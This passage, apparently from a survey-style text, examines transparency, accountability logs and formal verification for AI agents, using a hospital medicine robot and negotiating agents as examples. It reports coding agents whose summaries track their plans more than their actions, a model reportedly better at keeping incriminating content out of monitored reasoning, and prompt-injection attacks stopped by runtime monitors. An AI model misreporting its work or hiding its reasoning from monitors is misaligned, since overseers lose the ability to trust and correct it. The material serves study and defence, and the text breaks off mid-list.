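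Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose that a software agent's log should at least record when the agent started, stopped or changed status; what it did; which decisions it made or referred to a person; and what people then approved or changed. They illustrate the proposal with an email agent but have not tested it.

A complete log is only the first step in holding someone to account. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on an analysis with three phases, in which one party gives an account, another questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and decides on any sanction. A log can't answer questions, so someone at the hospital or the manufacturer will have to answer them after a wrong delivery.

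### A robot waiting at the lift

Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes proposed a widely used model of what an agent should show while it is working. Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, summarise transparency in this model as an agent's ability to make people aware of its goals, actions, reasoning and expectations. The model's three levels follow an older account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it, and project what will happen next.

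Suppose the medicine robot has stopped in front of a lift:

| Level | What the robot's screen could show | What a nurse could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current status and plan | Taking insulin to Ward 6 by lift B. Charge 40 per cent. | Check that it has the right medicine and destination |
| 2. Reasoning | Lift A is out of order, and the ramp would take nine minutes longer. | Tell it that lift A is working again |
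| 3. Projected outcomes | Should arrive at 14:20, with a one in five chance of arriving after 14:30. | Decide whether to fetch the insulin herself |

With only the first level, the nurse can't tell whether the robot is waiting sensibly or has broken down. The third level is the easiest to check, because the hospital can test the robot's calibration by comparing a few hundred forecasts with the actual arrival times. The second level is much harder to check. The nurse can find out whether lift A is out of order, but not whether that was why the robot chose lift B.

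The model covers what people need while the robot is working. It is less useful to a safety inspector before the robot's first delivery or to an investigator after an accident.

### A scale from 0 to 5

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers all of these people. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft standard, which they helped write. It defines transparency as giving people honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to them. The information can come from the system or its designers.

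The draft distinguishes between users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that is achievable. The final version, IEEE (2022), followed the next March, and IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that it has five levels for each group. In abbreviated form, the draft's levels for robots were as follows for two of the groups:

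| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
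| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for displaying the log |

Each level for investigators includes the levels below it, but a designer can give users an interactive guide without a written manual. The standard is testable because an assessor can check whether a robot has each feature. But a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual alone could be enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a system "compliant" without listing its level for each group.

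A high level of transparency isn't always necessary. One of their examples, a fictional robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals, needs only level 3 for accident investigators because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The medicine robot chooses its own routes, so investigators might well need to know why it took a particular route.

In 2021, most robots couldn't answer a user's "why" questions. A language model can now answer any such question fluently, so the feature that level 3 requires would be easy to add, but the answers may be false. The definition requires honesty, which an assessor can't establish just by checking that the robot answers. Some of the drafters doubted whether a system should interpret its own behaviour at all, since the interpretation could introduce errors that a plain log would not.

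### A temperature that never shows

Control theory has a more exact concept of what an observer can learn. Engineers call a system observable if someone who knows its equations and the commands it has received can work out its complete state by watching its outputs for long enough. (The term is stricter here than in the research on human-agent teams.) The state x changes according to the matrix A, as in the example of the joystick, and the observer sees only the output

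y(t) = C x(t)

where the matrix C picks out what the sensors report. For a state made up of n numbers, the test is whether the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, up to CAⁿ⁻¹, include n independent ones.

Suppose the medicine robot has a cool box for vaccines. Its state is two numbers, its position along a corridor and how many degrees too warm the box is. The robot sends the pharmacist only its position, so C = (1, 0). If the box stays at the same temperature and has no effect on how the robot moves, A is the identity matrix and CA is also (1, 0):

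| | Position | Excess temperature |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 |
| CA | 1 | 0 |

The two rows are the same, so the system isn't observable. The pharmacist could follow the robot on her map all day without learning whether the vaccines had spoiled, because a robot with a warm box would take the same path as one with a cold box.

Now suppose the robot falls 0.1 metres short on each step for every degree of excess temperature. CA becomes (1, −0.1), which is independent of C, so the pharmacist can work out the temperature from the robot's movement. If the pharmacist tells the robot to advance 1 metre and it advances only 0.7, the box is 3 degrees too warm.

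The slow robot shows how observability differs from transparency. It is observable to a pharmacist who knows the equations, but a nurse who sees it moving slowly will probably think its battery is low. Observability depends on what the outputs contain, while transparency also depends on what a particular person can learn from them. Either would have helped the user with two buttons, who couldn't see which state her agent was in.

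### One bedroom and three bathrooms

If the case for transparency is right, seeing how a system works should improve people's expectations of it, and better expectations should help them notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both steps with a program that estimates the prices of New York apartments, in four online experiments with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 people.

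In one experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same price estimates from a program, but only some people saw the program's formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The two-fact version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the program would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the apartment's price themselves. Those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the program's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact version's predictions. Both groups would have made better estimates, on average, by copying the program.

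The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the program priced it unreasonably high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula shows that two extra bathrooms add $700,000. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which used prices scaled down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the program, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the program. In the fourth, the difference returned but essentially disappeared when the researchers added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People had apparently been so occupied with the numbers in the formula that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual.

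Transparency helped people predict the program, at least when the formula was simple, but didn't help them catch its worst mistakes. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and estimating a price is much simpler than supervising an agent. The researchers, however, could see from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they chose the odd apartments to exploit this. A safety certifier with time and a reason to look for faults might benefit from the same information that distracts a user.

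### Agents that write their own reports

With language models, the system that does the work often writes the explanation too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied whether such explanations help people spot wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight answers by a language model to difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

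| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the written reasoning made people accept more correct answers and no more wrong ones. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of both, though mostly of correct answers. These results are weaker than the paper's conclusion that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Showing arguments both for and against an answer looks best, but each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference between 54 and 47 per cent could easily be chance.

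However, all the groups did poorly. The best were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants were also poor judges of which explanations described the model's thinking. They most often called the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust something, model-written explanations improved their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. Persuasive explanations do little harm if the model is nearly always right, but Palod and colleagues made sure that half of theirs accompanied wrong answers, which may explain why the results differ.

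Agents that carry out long tasks also report on what they have done. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' final summaries with automatic logs of their actions, drawing on 5,851 real sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Such omissions can be reasonable, since few developers want a list of every file the agent opened. But the summaries were no more or less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer can't treat an incomplete summary as a sign that the work needs correcting.

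The study also measured whether a summary was closer to the agent's plan than to what the agent did:

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

R, P and L are the sequences of steps in the report, the plan and the log, and C(R, X) is the share of the report's steps that also appear, in the same order, in X. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports all three steps, Rep is C(R, P) − C(R, L) = 3/3 − 2/3, or one third. Reports matched the plan more closely as the agent's actions departed from it, though they were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. A developer who remembers the plan may therefore be most reassured by the least accurate reports.

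How often the reports were false is still unknown. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked another language model whether the log supported each claim that simple rules couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 66, while hand coding accepted only 36, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A company that used one language model to check another's reports could also accept unsupported claims without noticing.

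### What a model writes before it acts

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can be informative because the model produces it in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If a problem is too long to solve in one pass, the model has to write down partial results and build on them, so some of the work takes place in the text. A reader may therefore learn that an agent is planning to exceed its authority before it does so.

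But a lot of the computation never appears in words. A model might choose an answer because of a hint in the question, then write a derivation that leaves the hint out. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which models' reasoning did not faithfully reflect how they reached their answers. As with an unobservable system, if different internal processes can produce the same text, nobody can tell from the text alone which one took place. Ordinary users see even less, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show them summaries instead of the reasoning itself.

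A model's written reasoning may be less informative than its predecessor's. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people or programs reading its reasoning were less able to detect misbehaviour. In Astra's system card, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and says it appeared across most output lengths.

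According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. The report is fairly credible, since OpenAI had little to gain commercially from publishing it.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, a model that reveals less will receive fewer of them even if it behaves no better. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning, which reduces this concern, but the company still concludes that auditors need methods that go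 beyond reading the reasoning.

Future models may do more of their work without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat their internal processing before writing the next piece of text. Several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all.

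### What openness costs

More information is often worse for someone in a hurry. Scali and Macredie imagine a software navigator that directs a human driver to a series of places. If there are only a few, the navigator can give the exact position of each. They suggest that it give only the next stop, and show roughly where the others are concentrated, when new places arrive faster than the driver can take them in. They had not yet tested this idea, but the apartment experiments support the concern behind it. People who saw the eight-fact formula had the most information but were the worst at predicting the program. *ReUseIt* (2025) reports that participants in a study of web agents asked for explanations in layers, so that they could choose how much detail to read.

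Transparency can also expose people who haven't agreed to it. Winfield and colleagues discuss a toy robot bear whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. They also point out that secrecy is often a first defence against attackers. Their hospital vacuum cleaner avoids the privacy problem by logging its decisions without personal data. It is harder to leave personal data out of the medicine robot's log, because an investigator may need to know whose insulin went missing. The hospital could log a code for each patient and keep the list of names elsewhere, but someone would then have to decide who may see the list.

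Records can also affect the people around an agent. Cranefield and Oren cite work suggesting that people become more cautious when they expect to have to justify themselves. If the robot logs the name of everyone who presses its stop button, a nurse may hesitate to press it.

The most serious drawback may be false reassurance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who ran three user studies of agents' activity logs. People found plain logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. A hospital could test its robot's screen for the same effect by arranging a few wrong deliveries of dummy medicines during a trial and counting how many the staff catch with the screen on and off.

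## How formal methods establish what an agent will do

A trial with dummy medicines shows how a hospital robot behaved during the trial. The hospital can't arrange every combination of open doors, flat batteries and people stepping out of lifts, so it has to guess about the rest. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for drawing conclusions about all the cases at once, including those nobody has tried. People who use them generally follow four steps:

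1. Write a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour they require or forbid. For example, the robot must never move while its lid is open.
2. Build a model of the robot and its surroundings, which lists the situations they can be in and how one situation can lead to another.
3. Prove that the model satisfies the specification, or have a program check that it does.
4. Monitor the real robot in operation, in case it or the hospital differs from the model.

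*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017), which is mainly about military aircraft, explains why testing alone is a poor basis for certifying autonomous systems. Testers can't try every combination of failures, so they usually test each piece of software separately and leave the interactions until later. Some aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, which an adaptive agent may not do. Certifiers also count on a human pilot to deal with whatever the tests missed, but an autonomous system may not have one.

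### "Always", "eventually" and "at most 2 per cent"

Temporal logic adds expressions about time to ordinary logic. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 that programmers use it to specify what their programs should do. G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". Some versions also use P to set a limit on a probability:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬(moving ∧ lid open) | The robot never moves with its lid open |
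| F delivered | The robot eventually delivers the medicine |
| G (called → F arrived) | Whenever a ward calls the robot, it eventually arrives |
| locked U badge shown | The lid stays locked until someone shows a badge |
| P≤0.02 [F collision] | The probability that the robot ever collides is at most 2 per cent |

A model checker is a program that checks every situation the model can reach. If one of them violates the specification, the checker produces the sequence of steps that leads to it, which engineers can use to find the fault. If the model includes probabilities, the checker calculates how likely a violation is.

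Suppose each delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, gets stuck and leads to another attempt with probability 0.08, and ends in a collision with probability 0.02. Let x be the probability that a delivery ever ends in a collision. The robot either collides on this attempt or tries again and faces the same probability x:

x = 0.02 + 0.08x

x = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 0.0217

The robot fails the 2 per cent limit, although each attempt on its own meets it. Allowing only one retry hardly helps, because the probability is then 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.02, or 0.0216. The hospital could send a porter after the first failed attempt, or the engineers could cut the risk on each attempt to 0.0184.

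The specification also covers only one delivery, so a hospital that wants to limit the risk of a collision over a year needs a specification that covers the whole year. Over 100 deliveries, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − (1 − 0.0217)¹⁰⁰, or about 89 per cent.

Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, as when a hospital doesn't know how often visitors step into the robot's path. The model can leave the visitors' choices open, and the checker then tests the robot against the choices that make a collision most likely. If the robot still passes, the result holds whatever visitors do.

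The main practical difficulty is the number of possible situations. A model with 300 yes-or-no facts has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers avoid listing them all by handling large groups of similar situations together, but a detailed model of a busy hospital can still be far too big to check.

### Proofs and monitors

Theorem proving can cover an unlimited number of cases. Suppose the hospital buys more robots, divides its corridors into sections, and lets a robot enter a section only if it is empty. The robots move one at a time. To prove that two robots never share a section, an engineer shows that they all start in different sections and that no permitted move can put two in the same section. The proof works for any number of robots, whereas a basic model checker would need a separate run for each number. Software can check such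 a proof and often fill in the routine steps, but finding the right argument may take an expert weeks.

A runtime monitor checks an agent's actions during operation and can block or replace them. Lyons and colleagues describe a version in which an autonomous system checks its own behaviour against "run-time contracts", changes its response to comply, and tells the operator what it has done. A monitor doesn't need a model of how the agent chooses its actions, so engineers can monitor agents that are too complicated to verify.

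However, a monitor can enforce only some kinds of specification. It can keep the motor off while the lid is open, but it can never establish that the robot has violated "eventually delivers the medicine", because the robot might still deliver it later. If the specification sets a 30-minute deadline, the monitor can detect a violation, but only once the delivery is already late.

| | What it establishes | What it assumes |
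|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Every possible run of the model meets the specification, or some run breaks it | The model is accurate and small enough to check |
| Theorem proving | The specification follows from stated assumptions, for any number of cases | The assumptions are true and somebody can find a proof |
| Runtime monitor | The actions it lets through obey its rules | It sees every relevant action, interprets it correctly and intervenes in time, and its intervention is safe |

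Intervening safely is hard because the safe action depends on the situation. Stopping, for example, is usually safe in a corridor but not in the doors of a lift. Engineers can combine verification with monitoring by verifying a small monitor and using it to oversee a large, unverified agent. This is close to the small verified module that Carey wanted for off switches.

### Checking why an agent took the ramp

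Some agents are built so that people can verify their reasons as well as their actions. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps explicit lists of its beliefs and goals, along with plans for what to do in each case. One of the medicine robot's plans might be: "If the goal is to reach Ward 6, and I believe that both lifts are out of order, take the ramp."

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues have developed model checking for agents of this kind. Their specifications can mention beliefs and goals, for example:

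G (takes ramp → (believes lift A is broken ∧ believes lift B is broken))

A model checker runs the agent's own program with every combination of beliefs that its sensors might give it. This can prove, for example, that a robot never takes the ramp unless it believes both lifts are broken. The program makes that belief a condition of the plan to take the ramp, so an explanation that cites the belief describes the actual cause. Nobody knows how to reliably find the corresponding beliefs in a language model.

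The method verifies that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true, so the robot could reason correctly and still take the ramp because of a false belief. The guarantee Winikoff described for cars has the same limitation. Fisher, Dennis and colleagues accept this limitation and leave engineers to test the sensors and motors by other means.

This lets developers combine a learned vision system with a verified decision-maker. The harder restriction is that someone has to write the plans in advance. That is realistic for an agent that moves medicines around a hospital, but not for an email assistant, which has to handle requests its makers never thought of.

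### Trust as the property to check

Some logics treat trust itself as a property to check. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) defines PRTL*, which extends a probabilistic temporal logic with beliefs, goals, intentions and trust. PRTL* builds on Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust as a structure of beliefs and goals.

Their main example is a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the total into $40 and then either shares it equally or keeps it all. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be a long-term investor or an opportunist. In the example, Bob will share if he is an investor who believes Alice is keen to invest, and will keep the money if he is an opportunist. Once she has invested, the logic gives three different answers about whether he will share:

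- Competence trust assumes the most favourable intention open to Bob. He is able to share whichever type he is, so it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.
- Disposition trust assumes the least favourable intention he might actually adopt. It is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.
- Alice's belief uses only her own expectations. She thinks an investor would share three times out of four, so it is ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0 = ⅜.

Disposition trust is higher than Alice's belief because it takes account of Bob's real strategy, which she can't see. Huang and colleagues recognise that this doesn't realistically describe what she thinks, and suggest a variant based only on her expectations. The original may still be useful to a designer who knows how an agent works. The difference between ½ and ⅜ comes from a mistake in Alice's beliefs about Bob, and a designer who wants warranted trust needs to find such mistakes.

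The logic can also express statements about trust over time, such as that a user will eventually trust a robot to finish a task with probability at least 0.9. But Huang and colleagues prove that PRTL* is undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly answer every question written in it. This is true even for questions about one agent's beliefs. The agents remember everything they have observed, so there is no limit to the number of histories, and of beliefs based on them, that a checker might have to consider.

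Huang and colleagues then find restricted versions that a computer can decide. One leaves out "always" and "until" and limits how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Another can be decided in polynomial time, which usually makes large problems much more manageable, but it covers only a narrow kind of question, such as whether there is at least a given probability that a nurse will eventually become certain that a robot has broken down for good. They had not yet built a working checker for any of these versions.

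Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, use theorem proving instead. Event-B is a method in which engineers start with a simple model and add detail in stages, proving that each new stage is consistent with the last. In their example, a customer wants an autonomous vehicle to deliver 5 kg of groceries. They argue that its past deliveries are not enough, since its battery may be low today. Their model adds one condition for trust at each stage:

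1. The vehicle is able to deliver the groceries.
2. The customer knows what the vehicle can do.
3. The vehicle is committed to this delivery.

The specification requires that two properties always hold. No agent may trust itself with a task, and for every customer and task there must be some group of vehicles that the customer can trust. The proof tool Rodin automatically verified that adding a new trust relationship preserves both properties. Without the conditions about knowledge and commitment, the proofs failed.

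Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah call this an initial step, and it is a small one. Commitment is either true or false, and the step they verify adds trust but never removes it, so it doesn't cover a battery that runs down after the customer places the order. Their definition of trust also requires the customer to verify that the vehicle is able and committed, which is closer to knowing that the vehicle is trustworthy than to the attitude people usually call trust.

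### Putting rules around a language model

Nobody can write out a language model's plans or list every situation it might face, so most work on language-model agents focuses on checking what they try to do. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For a banking agent, the trigger might be an attempted transfer, the condition that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response to ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the language model reconsider.

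The researchers tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 per cent. But 58 of the 422 were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault it had been told to include. Without these, the detection rate is 91 per cent, which fits the paper's claim of over 90 per cent. On inspection, the researchers judged another 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules caught only three of 25 attempts in a category of subtle information leaks.

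With the rules in place, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous actions in any of the ten categories tested. Without them, for example, it had carried out 79 per cent of the instructions that would break or drop things. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds, while the agents typically ran for 10 to 25 seconds.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write them instead, its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code. These rules tended to protect only files like those in the examples the model was given. Its rule to prevent unsafe pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A rule it wrote for a self-driving car made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

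These rules are monitors, and nobody has proved that their conditions are correct. A condition about family members is only as accurate as the list it uses. Asking the user works only if she reads the question, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. A user states a rule in ordinary language, such as that an agent must not email anyone outside the company. A language model turns this into a short program, together with conditions that should be true before and after the program runs. The system puts questions to the user about anything ambiguous and tests the program on examples. A theorem prover then tries to establish

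{before} program {after}

A successful proof shows that if the "before" conditions are true when the program runs, it will finish with the "after" conditions true. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error to revise the program. The finished program then serves as a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it.

Miculicich and colleagues tested it on a benchmark in which attackers try to take over an agent, for example by hiding instructions in its input. These are the average results when the agent used Claude Sonnet 4:

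| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.9% | 89.0% |
| A language model judges each action | 0% | 68.3% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 85.1% |

The agent completed 99.8 per cent of tasks when nobody attacked it. VeriGuard stopped no more attacks than the simpler defence, but it interfered much less with the agent's work. In a separate test with another model, the attacks had already stopped succeeding before the researchers added the proof. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof improved security, though the proof might help against attacks the benchmark doesn't include.

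The result also depends on how the system responds to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Telling the agent about the violation and letting it replan preserved most of its usefulness, but 11.9 per cent of attacks still succeeded. The best results came from combining this approach with blocking the forbidden tool.

The proof covers only the program, not the two language models that the program depends on. One model writes the conditions that the program must satisfy, so the user has to check that they express what she meant. If she isn't available, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation. The other model reads the agent's proposed action and extracts the facts that the program needs.

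Miculicich and colleagues illustrate this last step with a request to email two people, one identified by address and the other only by name. The expected output contains addresses for both, although the text never gives the second person's. If she works for another company, the verified program would approve the email based on an address the language model had guessed.

Pro2Guard, a later proposal from the AgentSpec group, learns a probabilistic model from records of an agent's behaviour. It intervenes when the agent becomes too likely to reach an unsafe state, so it applies the calculation for the medicine robot while the agent is running. Such combinations of formal verification and runtime monitoring are still uncommon. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance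 computing, and communication networks, and found little integration of the two in any of these fields.

### Why a general checker is impossible

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Some people take this to show that nobody can verify an intelligent agent.

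Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether an agent will ever send a customer's password to a stranger. For any program, one could build an agent that runs the program and sends the password only if the program finishes. Checking that agent would then show whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

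The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but a hospital can still accept only agents that come with a proof and reject the others, including some that would have been safe. Restricting PRTL* avoided a similar obstacle by giving up some generality. Engineers can also change an agent's design to make it easier to verify. If all outgoing messages have to pass through a small program that removes passwords, they can prove that no password gets out that way, whatever the rest of the agent does.

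The more immediate problem with large language models is that nobody designed them to be easy to verify. Training produces billions of numbers, with no separate part that corresponds to a rule such as "never reveal a password". Researchers can prove some facts about small neural networks, such as that slight changes to an input won't change the answer, but these proofs take far more computation as networks grow. They also require a precise description of the relevant inputs, and nobody has one that covers all the emails an assistant might receive.

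### A robot that never leaves its bay

The medicine robot could satisfy "never collide" by never leaving its charging bay. Requiring it to deliver within 30 minutes rules this out, but the robot could still arrive on time and leave the insulin in an empty corridor. The hospital can keep adding conditions, but a proof does not reveal conditions that nobody has thought of.

Writing a specification can expose some of these mistakes. The 2 per cent limit proved ambiguous when somebody had to decide whether it applied to an attempt, a delivery or a year. Engineers can also check whether a useless design would meet the specification, as the robot that stays in its bay meets "never collide". But the email assistant that copied messages to an advertiser at midnight would satisfy any specification that didn't mention the copying, and its makers were unlikely to have written a rule against behaviour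 they had chosen.

Even a complete specification applies to a model, and the engineers had to estimate this model's probabilities. The figure of 0.0217 is exact if their estimates are right. But if they saw ten collisions in 500 attempts, the true collision rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 3.7 per cent. With the retries, the risk per delivery is then about 1 to 4 per cent, so the test results don't establish whether the robot meets its limit.

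The model might also have the wrong structure. It treats every attempt alike, but a robot may have got stuck because a wheel is loose. If this raises the probability of a collision to 0.10 on every later attempt, the total becomes

0.02 + 0.08 × (0.10 / 0.92) ≈ 0.0287

More runs of the model checker would never reveal the loose wheel, because the model doesn't contain one, but monitoring the robot might. If retries end in collisions more often than predicted, the hospital can stop using the robot until someone has corrected the model. Al-Refai and colleagues cite an international safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, which recommends defining the operating conditions, detecting when a system has left them, and then switching to a safe fallback.

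### "Guaranteed safe AI" and its critics

The most ambitious plan for applying formal methods to AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that a safe system have three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

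Researchers recognise that the world model is the difficult part. It doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for more possibilities than really exist, because a proof that covers them all also covers the real one. Researchers hope that AI systems will help people write the models and find the proofs. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so people could use a proof from an AI system they didn't trust.

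In an essay from the same year on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about AI's effects on the physical world are unlikely soon. Proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about the world is only as accurate as the description of the world it starts from. To prove that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, researchers would need a far more detailed model of the human body than any that exists, and more data about particular people than anyone could collect. Better AI might speed up the mathematics without supplying that data.

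Dickson's objection is strongest against guarantees about harm in general. Allowing for extra possibilities doesn't help much with such guarantees, because a model broad enough to include everything people might do with an answer would also include disasters, and almost no useful system would pass. The objection is much weaker when a system can affect the world in only a few ways that engineers understand well. The medicine robot can move, stop and open its lid, and a hospital can measure how far it travels after the brakes come on. The email assistant, however, mainly affects the people who read its messages, and no world model predicts what they will do next.

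## Agents that negotiate

A negotiating agent should be predictable to its principal but not fully predictable to its counterpart, the person or agent on the other side, who would profit from predicting it. For example, a user who asks her email assistant to buy a second-hand bicycle wants to know how it will bargain, but she loses money if the seller knows too. The assistant can be more predictable to her than to the seller because predictability depends on what the observer knows, and the seller doesn't know her spending limit.

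### Going up by 5 each round

Suppose the user would pay up to 100 for the bicycle and the seller would accept 60 or more. A sale at price p is worth 100 − p to the user and p − 60 to the seller. These gains always add up to 40, so the two sides are bargaining over how to divide it.

A buyer's agent opens at 60 and raises its offer by 5 each round until it reaches 100, the most the buyer will pay. If the agent's maker publishes this rule, the seller can wait eight rounds and sell for 100. He gets the whole 40 between the opening offer and her limit, and she gains nothing, even though her agent did exactly what she expected. The seller gains by waiting as long as each round of delay costs him less than 5.

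Now suppose the agent sometimes walks away instead of raising its offer. At 80, the seller would gain 20 by accepting. Waiting one more round would bring him 25, but only if the agent stays. If it leaves with probability q, waiting is worth 25(1 − q) on average, so he does better to accept 80 when q is above one fifth. This protects the user from sellers who hold out for a higher offer, but her agent will lose some bicycles.

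Predictable concessions cost the user money, but being predictable to the other side can help when the agent is committed to a fixed offer. If the agent's published rule were to offer 65 once and then leave, and the seller was sure that nobody could change it, he would do best to accept. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed commitments of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The strategy fails if the seller has an agent committed to 95, because the two sides then can't reach a deal.

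### Proving a limit without revealing it

The user doesn't need to know the final price in advance. She mainly needs to know that her agent will never pay more than 100, which is a much more limited property than its full strategy:

G (pays → price ≤ 100)

A runtime monitor that controls the payment can enforce this no matter how the agent bargains, and the agent's offers can still be secret or partly random.

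If a seller saw a proof that a buyer's agent never pays more than 100, the seller would learn the buyer's limit, which is the number she most wants to hide. The agent's maker could instead prove publicly that the agent never exceeds whatever limit its user sets, and keep the number private. The seller needs a different guarantee, such as that the agent will pay what it has agreed to pay. Disclosing the agent's design is the most dangerous kind of transparency for a bargainer, while a log that only the buyer reads after the sale does not weaken her position in that sale.

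### Rules that remove the need for secrecy

In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin considered how to design a protocol, the rules of a negotiation, for agents whose makers each want the best result for themselves. They proposed five criteria:

- Efficiency. The agents don't miss a deal that would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
- Stability. No maker gains by switching to another strategy while everyone else keeps to the recommended one.
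- Simplicity. The agents need little computing and few messages.
- Distribution. No central authority has to make the decision.
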